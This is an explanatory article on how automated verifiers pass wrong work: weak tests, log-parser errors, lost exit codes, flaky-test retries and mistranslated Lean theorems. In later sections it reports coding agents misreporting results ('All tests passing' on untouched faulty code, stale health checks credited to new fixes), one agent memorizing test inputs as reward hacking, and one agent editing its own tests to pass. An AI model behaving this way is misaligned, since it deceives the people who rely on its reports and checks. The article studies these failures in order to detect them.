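# False negatives of automated verifiers and how to handle conflicting test signals

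## What a verifier does and the two ways it can be wrong

An automated verifier is a program or model that decides whether a piece of work passes. Examples include a test suite, a script that compares an answer with an answer key, and a language model that reads code and returns a verdict. Software teams use verifiers to decide which code changes go into a product, and AI developers use them to score models on benchmarks and to reward models in training. The model or person whose work the verifier checks is the generator. A false negative, as software testers use the term, occurs when the verifier passes work that is wrong.

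### One change, from test run to merge

The Python library seaborn draws charts, and its function PolyFit fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. A GitHub issue asking that PolyFit handle missing data is now a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark that grades AI coding agents on real issues. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines the patch that one agent, IBM SWE-1.0, wrote for this task. The patch drops missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two columns now differ in length.

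The original test for this issue uses data with values missing from both columns, so the lengths match, the function returns, and the test passes. No test covers the case where a value is missing from x alone, which makes the same function stop with an error, the sort of failure the issue was about.

The script that launches the tests, called a harness, then collects the results. The tests print to a log, and a parser searches the log for each test's name and outcome. SWE-bench has a parser for each repository. These parsers use hand-written text patterns and average about 23 lines.

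In SWE-bench, the verdict comes from the parser. A working development pipeline may have one more step, in which a language model, sometimes a small and cheap one, reads the log or condenses it into a report. Whoever merges the change then relies on a line such as "all tests pass", several steps removed from the code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand off a task and come back to a report instead of following each action, and agents that resume the work later and depend on the same records. The seaborn patch would be reported as passing in such a pipeline, because the steps after the test run only pass along what the tests found.

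### Two errors and two rates

Taken as a single verifier, the whole chain has four possible outcomes.

| | The work is right | The work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict: pass** | correct pass | missed failure |
| **Verdict: fail** | false alarm | caught fault |

The miss rate, β = P(pass | wrong), is the share of wrong work that passes. The false-alarm rate, α = P(fail | right), is the share of correct work that fails. Each rate uses only one column of the table. Subtracting both from 1 gives Youden's index, J = 1 − α − β, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) apply in *Rate or Fate?* to the checkers that reward models in training. At J = 1 the checker is perfect, at J = 0 it does no better than chance, and below 0 it passes wrong work more often than correct work. A verifier that passes everything has α = 0 and β = 1, so J = 0.

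Real verifiers fall in between and differ in which error they make more often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one comparison on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. A rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. These rates can be measured because MATH-500 has an answer key. In ordinary use, nobody knows whether a change is correct, so both rates have to be estimated.

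### Opposite errors under one name

The term "false negative" can mean either a missed failure or a false alarm, depending on the source. ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3*, from the American board that certifies software testers, defines a false-negative result as one that "fails to identify the presence of a defect that is actually present", and lists "false-pass result" as a synonym. Computer security uses the term the same way. *False Negative*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, includes the definition "Incorrectly classifying malicious activity as benign". But *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, uses the term for cases "where verifiers wrongly reject correct model outputs", which are false alarms in the table above.

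Both usages are correct. A tester is looking for defects, so finding one is the positive event and overlooking one is a false negative. Someone who trains a model is looking for correct answers to reward, so the positive event is the verifier accepting a correct answer.

| Neutral term | Rate | In software testing | In most training papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed failure | β | false negative, false pass | false positive |
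| false alarm | α | false positive, false fail | false negative |

This mix-up can lead someone to choose the wrong fix. Xu and colleagues propose a small model that rechecks answers the rule-based checker has rejected. It can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse. Someone who installed it to reduce false negatives in the tester's sense would leave every missed failure in place and probably add some. The confusion doesn't affect J, which subtracts both rates and so stays the same if their names are swapped.

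### Test gaps and misreported results

The seaborn patch is an example of a test gap, where the tests ran and passed but did not check the behavior that was wrong. A misreported result is a different kind of missed failure, where a test failed or never ran but the final report lists it as a pass.

Yu and colleagues found both test gaps and misreported results in SWE-bench. To look for test gaps, they had a language model write additional tests, compared each agent's patch with the reference solution on those tests, and reviewed the discrepancies by hand. In SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, 23 tasks had insufficient tests, and 170 of the 599 patches that had passed those tasks were wrong (28.4%). In SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that human annotators had already screened, 92 of 584 such patches were wrong (15.7%). The misreported results came from the parser that reads the test logs.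 When a test's log entry ran over two lines, the parser could mistake a descriptive message such as "Regression for #9362" for the test's name and lose the real name. With a repaired parser, Yu and colleagues identified 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified that the benchmark had marked as passed.

Each kind of error needs its own repair. The seaborn case needs a new test with a value missing from x alone. A better parser would not help there, because the log was accurate. Yu and colleagues repaired the parser because new tests don't help when the harness loses their results. When a model writes the report, the repair is to compare its claims with the record of what ran. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for its final program on both development cases. Yet the file it delivered differs from every version it had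 run, so those runs could not have shown what was wrong in that file. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 agent reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them, though by no means all of those claims concern tests.

The two kinds can be hard to tell apart from the report alone. In a case from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, the agent reported "All tests passing" and declared the task complete. It had not touched the faulty function, which still contained an inverted condition. The visible tests checked only that the code could be imported and that it handled empty dictionaries, so they never reached the fault. A hidden check with a non-empty dictionary failed. The evaluation classed the report as deceptive, reasonably, since the agent also announced that the system was ready for release. But the missed failure is a test gap, because the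 bug would have remained even if the agent had honestly reported that the visible tests passed.

Testers call the source of a test's right answers an oracle, and finding one is an older problem that underlies gaps in tests. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the research on this problem and compares real oracles with an imaginary one that is always right. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct (β = 0) and complete if it accepts everything correct (α = 0). In general, it cannot be both. When no specification or reference program can supply the answer, a person has to, and that person may know of expectations that nobody wrote down. Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives an example of each error. A program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 after ten hours matches its expected output but is clearly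 broken. A network printer that misses a one-minute deadline because another computer sent it a long document fails its test but may have behaved correctly.

### What a pass is worth

Even when both error rates are known, how reliable a pass is also depends on the base rate of faults, which is the share of submitted work that is wrong before any check. For example, a verifier with β = 10% and α = 5% might check two batches of 1,000 changes.

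| | 200 of 1,000 broken | 600 of 1,000 broken |
|---|---|---|
| Broken changes that pass | 20 | 60 |
| Correct changes that pass | 760 | 380 |
| All changes that pass | 780 | 440 |
| **Broken share of the passes** | **2.6%** | **13.6%** |
| Correct changes that fail | 40 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 92% |
| J | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The verifier is the same in both columns, but a change that passes is five times as likely to be broken in the second batch. That batch might come from a weaker generator, or from the same generator on harder tasks. If π is the base rate of broken changes, the broken share of the passes is πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α)).

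This share is easy to confuse with β when reading published figures. The 28.4% from SWE-bench Lite is a share of the patches that passed, on tasks with known weak tests, whereas β is the share of wrong patches that pass. Similarly, Xu and colleagues report that 38.5% of the answers one mathematics checker rejected were correct. That is a share of the rejections, and α may be much lower or higher. In the first batch above, 40 of the 220 failed changes are correct (18.2%), while α is 5%.

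Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, barely reflects the difference between the batches. It equals 1 − πβ − (1 − π)α, which weights each error rate by its column's share of the work, so missed failures barely lower accuracy when most work is right. With 20 broken changes in 1,000, a verifier that passes everything is 98% accurate but has a J of 0.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues at Meta (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* how accuracy can lead to the wrong choice of verifier. They compared two judges on 1,000 model responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Judge A missed 20 of the violations and judge B missed 36. Judge B still had the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because it raised fewer false alarms and over nine-tenths of the responses broke no rule. Judge A had the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy, (J + 1)/2, which ranks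 verifiers exactly as J does but on a more familiar scale.

J also determines how much of a real difference a verifier preserves. Between the two batches, the share of correct changes falls by 40 points, from 80% to 40%. The pass rate falls by only 34 points, from 78% to 44%, because J is 0.85 and 0.85 × 40 = 34. A team that judges quality by its pass rate will therefore underestimate a decline.

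The verifier is still useful on the worse batch. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures a verifier's benefit as the percentage of accepted work that is correct minus the percentage of all the generator's work that is correct. By that measure, the verifier adds about 17 points on the first batch (from 80% to 97.4%) and about 46 on the second (from 40% to 86.4%). It helps more on the second batch, but the work it accepts there is still less safe to merge.

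### Why a missed failure usually costs more

If the verifier rejects a change, the generator tries again or a person looks at it. If the verifier accepts the change, it ships. Lu and colleagues' experiments have the same asymmetry, since a model keeps producing solutions until the verifier accepts one, up to ten times. A false alarm therefore leads to another attempt, while a missed failure ends the search with a wrong solution.

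Correcting a false assurance takes time even when the user notices it. Yang and colleagues found that when a user challenged an agent's claim, resolving the matter took the user another 4.3 turns of conversation on average. The agent spent a mean of 12.71 minutes writing responses and running tools, excluding the time users spent before replying. These cases take less effort than others because someone noticed the problem while the session was still at hand. False alarms also waste computing time on a retry, which replaces a correct change with a new one that may be wrong.

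J gives the two errors equal weight, so it isn't enough to choose between two verifiers when one error is worse than the other. Suppose a second verifier has the rates reversed, with β = 5% and α = 10%, so its J is also 0.85. On the batch with 200 broken changes, it misses 10 instead of 20 but raises 80 false alarms instead of 40, so it is the better choice if a missed failure is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. On the batch with 600 broken changes, it misses 30 fewer failures and raises 20 more false alarms, so it is the better choice even if a missed failure is no worse than a false alarm.

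## How a test suite passes work that is wrong

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with an expected answer. A passing suite shows that the program gave acceptable answers on the inputs in the suite. Anyone who relies on the pass assumes that the program would also give acceptable answers on all other inputs. A test gap is a case where that assumption fails.

### A wrong function that passes its tests

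HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 small Python tasks. One of them asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a solution by ChatGPT that sorts the common elements and then, in its last step, converts the sorted list to a set. Python sets do not keep their order. A function with the same fault can be as short as this:

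```python
def common(l1, l2):
    result = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(result))
```

HumanEval's tests for the task include the pairs [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2]; [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4]; and [4, 3, 2, 8] and []. The function passes all of them because the standard Python interpreter happens to list a small set of whole numbers from 0 to 7 in ascending order. Having 8 as a common element would reveal the fault, but 8 appears only in the first list of a pair. The tests lack a pair such as [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1], for which the function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

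Even with that input, a test can pass wrong work if its assertion, the comparison it makes, is weaker than the requirement. An assertion that the result contains 1, 6 and 8 would accept [8, 1, 6], and an assertion that the function returns a list would accept any list.

Tests can also fail to catch a program that is too slow. In *Hoof, Paper, Scissors Triples*, a problem from the US computing olympiad (USACO), each cow has a strategy for a game. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a submission that scored 100 on the official tests, although it ends with a loop that takes n² steps when n cows share a strategy. The paper's code-judging agent, ARBITER, found the loop and built an input in which all 200,000 cows have the same strategy. The correct answer is zero because every game is a tie, but the program needs 40 billion steps and exceeds the time limit. The official tests enforced a time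 limit too, but they evidently had no input in which enough cows shared a strategy.

Tests in ordinary software projects often have gaps because a developer wrote them for one particular fix. The developer checks the cases that fix was meant to handle and has little reason to consider how a different patch might fail. The seaborn test from the previous section is an example. Such tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that they validate a specific change instead of setting a standard that any correct solution could meet. The same suite can therefore reject a correct patch and accept a wrong one.

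### How much a larger suite finds

Liu and colleagues used their tool, EvalPlus, to find out how many wrong solutions passed HumanEval's tests. EvalPlus prompted ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per task, then altered these at random to produce many more. This raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. For each input, EvalPlus compared the output of a model's solution with that of a reference program.

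GPT-4 wrote one solution for each of the 164 tasks. Of these, 145 (88.4%) passed the original tests and 125 (76.2%) passed the extended tests, so 20 of the 145 original passes (13.8%) were wrong. The miss rate β is much higher, about 51%, because only 39 solutions were wrong and the original tests passed 20 of them. The extended tests also changed the ranking of some models. On the original tests, ChatGPT tied with the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama and beat another, Phind-CodeLlama, but it scored below both on the extended tests.

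These figures are from 2023 and describe models that are long out of date, but they show that a handful of tests can establish little about even a very short program. They also depend on the reference programs being right. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 (11%) of HumanEval's reference solutions and rewrote the whole set. One faulty program, which checks whether dates are valid, rejects the 31st of every month because it lacks a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests caught the error.

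A correct reference program does not settle every case, since a short task description may not specify the right behavior. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers extended the tests of MBPP, another Python benchmark, only about half of the newly rejected solutions they inspected were wrong, and the larger suite had rejected the rest by mistake. For 83 of the tasks, Liu and colleagues tried to limit this problem by stating which inputs are valid and discarding all other inputs.

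### Why line coverage does not measure fault detection

Teams often judge how thorough a test suite is by its line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. A single test of `common` runs every line and gives 100% coverage, but the fault is still there. Coverage shows that a line ran, but not whether an assertion checked the result or whether the line would fail on a different value. It also cannot reveal missing code, because a special case that the programmer forgot has no line to run.

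Liu and colleagues' experiment gives a rough measure of the difference. They reduced their large suite in several ways, each time keeping the original tests and adding only enough new ones to preserve one property of the full suite. One version preserved branch coverage, which is stricter than line coverage because it requires the tests to take each path at every decision in the code. Another preserved the ability to detect small faults planted in the reference programs, and a third preserved the ability to detect mistakes that other models had made. The table gives the results for GPT-4, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

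| Suite | Tests per task | GPT-4 solutions that pass | Wrong solutions newly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 9.6 | 88.4% | 0 of 20 |
| Same branch coverage as the full suite | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 of 20 |
| Same detection of planted faults | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 of 20 |
| Same detection of other models' mistakes | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 of 20 |
| Full extended suite | 764.1 | 76.2% | 20 of 20 |

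The suite with full branch coverage catches only 4 of the 20 wrong solutions that the full suite catches. A suite of almost the same size, selected to detect planted faults, catches more than twice as many. These results come from only one model on one benchmark of short functions, but both suites cover the same small programs, so the difference must come from the choice of inputs.

### An audit of accepted contest programs

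HumanEval's tests were few and simple. AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, has a stronger incentive to test well because its hidden tests decide contestants' ratings. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checked 20,375 C++ programs that AtCoder had accepted across 106 medium-difficulty problems.

Xie and colleagues gave five coding agents the problem statements and one accepted solution to each problem, but not the official tests or the programs under audit. Each agent wrote up to 50 inputs per problem, and the researchers ran the accepted programs on them. An accepted program counted as wrong if it crashed or if its output differed from the majority answer of eight other accepted solutions. Failures counted only on inputs that a separate validator program had found legal under the problem's rules, since a program doesn't have to handle illegal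 inputs.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of the sample. The other four agents found 317 that Codex missed, bringing the total to 906, or 4.4%.

The 2.9% and 4.4% are shares of accepted programs, not miss rates, and both are minimums for this sample. Xie and colleagues left out programs that were merely too slow, so a fault like the one in the USACO submission would not count. They also dropped 1,094 suspect programs for which the agents had produced only illegal inputs, without looking for legal ones. The sample covers the first 200 accepted programs for each problem, which is 8.9% of those available, and they do not extend the rate to the whole site.

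Some of the missing inputs are tiny. One program prints 3 instead of 2 when the input is just 3. Another, which should find a repeated piece of text, prints 0 instead of 1 for "aa". A third makes a table one entry too small and crashes on "3 2 2". A language model sorted the 589 faults by type, and the most common was a forgotten special case, found in 97 programs. These labels are rough, since a second model agreed with only 43.3% of them in a sample of 60. Still, they suggest that coverage would have been a poor guide here, because it only measures how much of the existing code the tests run, and the code for a forgotten case doesn't exist.

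The eight reference solutions were also fallible as ground truth. On one problem, the audit at first flagged 123 accepted programs as wrong. Xie and colleagues withdrew all 123 findings after a vote among 200 accepted programs contradicted the reference solutions. One of the researchers checked a sample of 203 of the remaining 906 findings by hand and overturned none.

The official tests were reasonably thorough. Xie and colleagues also ran both sets of tests on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, again leaving out timeouts. The official tests caught 93.6% of them, the agents' tests between 91.9% and 93.2%, and the same number of random inputs 82.7%. Codex's tests missed 1,136 faulty programs that the official tests caught. A suite can therefore be better than the others overall and still pass hundreds of programs that one of them would reject.

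### Code fitted to the visible tests

Unlike AtCoder's contestants, who cannot see the official tests, a coding agent can often see the tests for its task, run them, and revise its code until they pass. An extreme version of `common` would store the expected answer for each pair of lists in the tests and look it up instead of comparing the lists.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far results on visible tests can diverge from results on hidden ones. It gives agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. Each task has a written specification, a visible suite in which each test checks one feature, and a held-out suite that tests features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping data separately, and a held-out test may need all three in one query. The specification already requires such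 combinations, and a reference program for every task passes both suites. The held-out suite therefore serves as the ground truth, and the gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their results on the held-out tests were much lower and varied widely. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between visible and held-out results was roughly 43 to 48 points under each of three strategies for revising the code. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, even though their visible results were similar.

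The gap also grew with the size of the task. On tasks whose reference program has fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. On tasks with more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the 90th-percentile gap grows by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. (Their abstract says 28 points and does not mention the percentile.) Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so a small task can still have a large gap.

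One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorized test inputs. In other programs, each feature worked alone but did not share data with the rest. Zhao and colleagues call the entire gap between passing the visible tests and working properly "reward hacking", meaning that the agent raised its score without doing what the user wanted. That description fits the compiler but is less convincing for the other programs, because a programmer who honestly built one feature at a time and never tried them together would leave the same gap. The visible tests are equally misleading in both cases. Revising the programs further against those tests did not reliably close the gap, and a later section explains how repeated attempts add to missed failures.

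The held-out suite is also a finite set of tests, so a program that passes both suites may still be wrong. The gap is a difference in the share of tests passed, so a gap of 40 points does not mean that 40% of the programs were faulty.

### "Would not be merged" and "is wrong"

Human review can find problems that no test in either suite covers, but it also applies a different standard. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) uses the decisions of maintainers, the people who approve changes to a software project, as ground truth. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models released between 2024 and 2025 for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

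The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without being told where any patch came from. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. The adjusted approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the pass rates from the automated tests, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment. After the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

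Maintainers could reject a passing patch because it did not solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because its quality was poor, for example if it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Tests should have caught the first two faults, but a patch rejected only for its style may work perfectly, and passing it was then correct. Fewer than half of the passing patches may therefore have been wrong. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also judged that more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

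Yu and colleagues' figure of 15.7% for the same benchmark counts only wrong behavior. It is not directly comparable with METR's result of a half because it covers only tasks with known weak tests, but the gap gives some idea of how much the result depends on the standard used to judge the work.

Some of the rejections were for more than minor problems. METR repeated the analysis, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, and the models' scores were again about half their test scores. This measure still mixes correctness with style, since progress toward a merge includes both.

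The adjustment for the human patches assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one, which may not hold if AI code is recognizable. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because maintainers could not run the usual automated checks and the agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as human contributors normally can. METR says that better instructions or feedback might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models.

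To check whether the tests also reject valid work, METR had maintainers review a small, non-random set of rejected patches. The patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found valid ones for only one issue. On this evidence, a pass from SWE-bench Verified is less trustworthy than a fail.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A program that checks mathematical proofs can pass work that is wrong, even though a proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. Lean is a widely used system of this kind. Its core, the kernel, checks that a proof written in Lean's language establishes a formal statement. But someone first has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel does not check the translation.

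Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined five benchmarks that test whether models can prove theorems in Lean. One problem, from an earlier version of the benchmark CombiBench, concerned the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The Lean translation expressed "smallest" by assuming that no smaller number is a period. In Lean the smaller numbers include zero, and shifting a sequence by zero places never changes it, so zero always counts as a period and the assumption is always false. Because anything follows from a contradiction, a prover can complete the task in a few steps without proving anything about periods, and Lean's kernel is right to accept the proof.

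Other translations lose part of the task. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the Lean version included only the inequality. A translated formula can also look right but mean something else, because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

Automated checks on 13 versions of the benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems, produced 4,833 findings. The versions overlap, and many findings are warnings about risky patterns that may be harmless, so this count is not an error rate. Of the findings, 398 (399 in the body of the paper) have mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a demonstration that its assumptions contradict each other. No such check can settle whether a statement expresses what its author meant. The ground truth for that is a person's reading of the original and its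 translation. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) uses automated checks for every task and adds this kind of reading for selected statements where a mistranslation seemed most likely.

A bad translation can also produce the opposite error. If the formal statement is false, it has no correct proof, so even a prover that could solve the original problem will fail. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that such defects can raise or lower the scores of theorem-proving models.

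Another reported failure, unrelated to translation, came from a bug in Lean. In versions before 4.20.0, the `apply?` command could report success even though no theorem had gone through the normal kernel check. The bug affected at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In these cases the success message was wrong, but the kernel had not accepted a bad proof.

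## How a failed test gets reported as a pass

The Lean bug caused a result to be misreported, and similar errors can occur at every step between a test and the final verdict. Suppose an online shop's software has 200 tests, and the test for refunds fails on the latest commit (a saved version of the code). A test runner executes the tests and prints their outcomes. A continuous integration (CI) system, which runs the tests automatically when someone changes the code, then marks the run green (pass) or red (fail). A person or a model may summarize the outcome for whoever approves the release. The refund test detected the fault, so if the final verdict is a pass, a later step failed to report it.

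### Lost exit codes

When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, which is 0 for success and anything else for failure. CI systems generally color a job by this number and ignore the printed text. A shell script normally returns only the exit code of its last command:

```sh
run_tests
echo "finished"
```

When the refund test fails, `run_tests` returns 1, but the script then runs `echo`, which returns 0, so the job is marked as passed. Adding `set -e` at the top makes the script stop at the first command that fails. That alone doesn't catch a failure in `run_tests | tee log.txt`, because the pipeline returns the exit code of `tee`, which just copies the output to a file. Storing the test runner's own exit code separately would expose the failure in both cases.

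*On the Illusion of Success* (Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam, 2025) uses the term "silent failure" for a job that CI marks as successful although it did not complete all its work. The paper examines 92 public reports of silent failures from the issue tracker of GitLab, a widely used CI provider. Ignored exit codes caused 17 of them, and ignored test failures caused three more. The most common causes were errors in handling files passed between jobs (26) and cache errors (21). These counts cover only failures that people noticed and reported, so they don't measure how often each kind occurs.

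The same researchers analyzed 142,387 jobs at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company. Developers had rerun 11% of the successful jobs without changing the code, and over a third of these reruns came more than 24 hours later. Successful jobs accounted for 51% of all reruns. Test jobs had 89% higher odds of a rerun than deployment and release jobs. Aïdasso and colleagues treat these reruns as signs of silent failure, and TELUS developers confirmed that they rerun jobs they distrust. But the 11% is not a miss rate, because developers may rerun jobs that worked and don't rerun jobs whose silent failures they never noticed.

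Sometimes a team chooses to ignore a failure. *Anticipating Future Build Results with BuildPredictor* (2026) cites an earlier study in which about 12% of builds had "actively ignored failures". Ignoring a failure can be sensible when the check is experimental, but the build's overall result then looks the same as if everything had passed. Listing each job's outcome would show the difference.

### Tests that never ran

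A job can also pass because the relevant test did not run. The refund test may have a skip marker, or the runner may not find the file that contains it. The output then shows 199 passes and no failures. In seven of the 92 GitLab issues, the CI system skipped some or all of a job's script and still marked the job as successful.

Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, describes a release gate, a check that must pass before a release can go ahead, which had this problem for about two weeks. One part of the gate had two checks and ran neither. Another had eight and ran six. Nobody had initialized one of the databases that the checks needed, so every check that used it stopped with an error. The gate recorded those checks as unavailable and then judged only the rest, roughly as follows:

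```python
finished = [c for c in checks if c.result is not None]
violations = [c for c in finished if c.result == "violation"]
passed = len(violations) == 0
```

If no check finished, both lists were empty, the number of violations was zero, and the gate passed. A separate rule in the same gate failed only if the combined result was "false". When nothing had run, the result was "no answer", so that rule passed as well.

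The missing record was the number of checks that should have run. Once Jeon added it, the build immediately failed on the same six of eight checks that it had been passing. This is one developer's anonymized account of one system, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but the faulty rule is easy to write by accident. A later section covers harnesses that treat missing evidence as failure.

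A timeout can have the same effect. Suppose the CI system stops a run of 200 tests after 150, before it reaches the refund test, and a script then searches the partial output for the word "FAILED", finds nothing and reports a pass. Some of the GitLab issues involved server clusters that stopped jobs partway through, and Aïdasso and colleagues list a longer timeout as one remedy for such infrastructure problems. Comparing the 150 completed tests with the 200 expected would expose the false pass, as would checking for a closing line that the runner prints only when it finishes. The duration can also be a clue, as with Jeon's gate, which finished in 48 seconds because much of its work never ran.

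### Results from an earlier commit

A report can contain a real pass from a different version of the code. CI jobs often save their results as files for later jobs to use, and the GitLab issues include cases where jobs fetched outdated versions of these files. If the report on the latest commit fails to upload and the next job uses yesterday's report instead, the refund test appears to pass because it passed yesterday.

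Yang and colleagues describe an agent that credited an old version's successful health check to a new fix. It had pushed the fix to a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". But the health check result listed an older commit. The old process was still running and the new build had not started. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were false or unsupported. In 12 of these, the agent credited work or results from one version to another. A pipeline can catch this by storing the commit's identifier with every result and comparing it with the commit under review. In the production case, the result already included the identifier, but the agent did not take it into account in its report.

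### Flaky tests and "retry until it passes"

A flaky test can pass and fail on the same code, for example if it depends on timing or a network connection. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) ran the tests of 22,352 Python projects up to 400 times and found that 7,571 of 876,186 tests, or about 0.9%, were flaky. According to the study, the most common response is to rerun a failed test several times and count it as passed if any rerun passes. *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (2023) reports that Microsoft and Google systematically use reruns to detect flaky tests, although some test frameworks discourage the use of the automatic reruns they offer.

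But a real fault can be intermittent too. Suppose the refund fault appears only when two requests arrive in a certain order, and the test fails in half of all runs. Three runs all fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, so at least one run passes 87.5% of the time. If a fault makes the test fail with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one pass in k runs is 1 − pᵏ.

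| How often the fault fails the test | Passes on the first run | Passes within 3 runs | Passes within 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 50% | 87.5% | 96.9% |
| 90% of runs | 10% | 27.1% | 41.0% |
| 99% of runs | 1% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| Every run | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Retries never hide a fault that makes the test fail every time. They hide fewer intermittent faults than the table shows if the runs are not independent, for instance because they all use the same overloaded machine.

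Teams accept this risk because retries remove false alarms. If the refund test also fails in 10% of runs on correct code, allowing three runs reduces its false-alarm rate α from 10% to 0.1%. But for the fault that appears half the time, the miss rate β rises from 50% to 87.5% and J falls from 0.40 to 0.12, so the test is much worse at distinguishing correct code from faulty code.

Ignoring flaky tests would hide many real faults in Google's Chromium project, the basis of the Chrome browser, though the number of flaky tests makes it tempting. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) found an average of 250 flaky tests in each build, but only one test that revealed a real fault in each failing build. Of Chromium's 209,530 tests, 24,820 failed at least once, and 22,477 of these were only ever flaky. The other 2,343 revealed a fault in at least one build,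 but 897 of them (38.3%) were flaky in other builds. In three-quarters of the failing builds, every test that revealed a fault was flaky in some other build. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024), citing nine months of Chromium data, reports that ignoring all failures of flaky tests would have missed 76% of the faults that broke working features.

Chromium's CI uses reruns to decide which failures are flaky, so a real but intermittent fault may be labeled "flaky" and never counted as a fault. The Chromium figures can therefore show what a team would lose by ignoring flaky tests, but not how many faults the reruns concealed.

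Other projects leave the decision to developers. In OpenStack, a cloud computing project, a developer can type "recheck" to run a failed build again on unchanged code. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (2023) examined this practice, and 42% of rechecked jobs changed outcome, according to the summary in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026). A changed outcome means that something was unstable, but either the pass or the failure could be right. In *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021), one developer praised a company system that scores tests for flakiness, saying that when it labels a test 90% flaky, "you can just go on with your day". Others quarantine flaky tests, so their failures no longer block a change, even if a failure is real.

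Reporting the history of attempts would expose the problem. A reviewer who sees "passed on attempt 3 of 3" instead of just "passed" knows that the test failed twice first.

### Tests edited by the agent under test

A coding agent can usually change tests as well as code. If it changes the refund test to expect the wrong amount, all 200 tests pass. Tripathi (2026), in *Your coding agent can cheat on its tests*, examined eight runs of one agent on SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of recent software bugs. In three of the four passing runs, the agent edited its own test files. In one of those three, a fix for the package manager conan, it rewrote a test to match its new code.

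The passes were still correct, because the benchmark restores the project's own version of the test files before grading, and the agent's fixes passed those tests. A team that relied on the edited tests would not have had that protection. The sample is tiny, and Tripathi built the tool that flagged the edits, but he checked each flagged edit against the actual changes.

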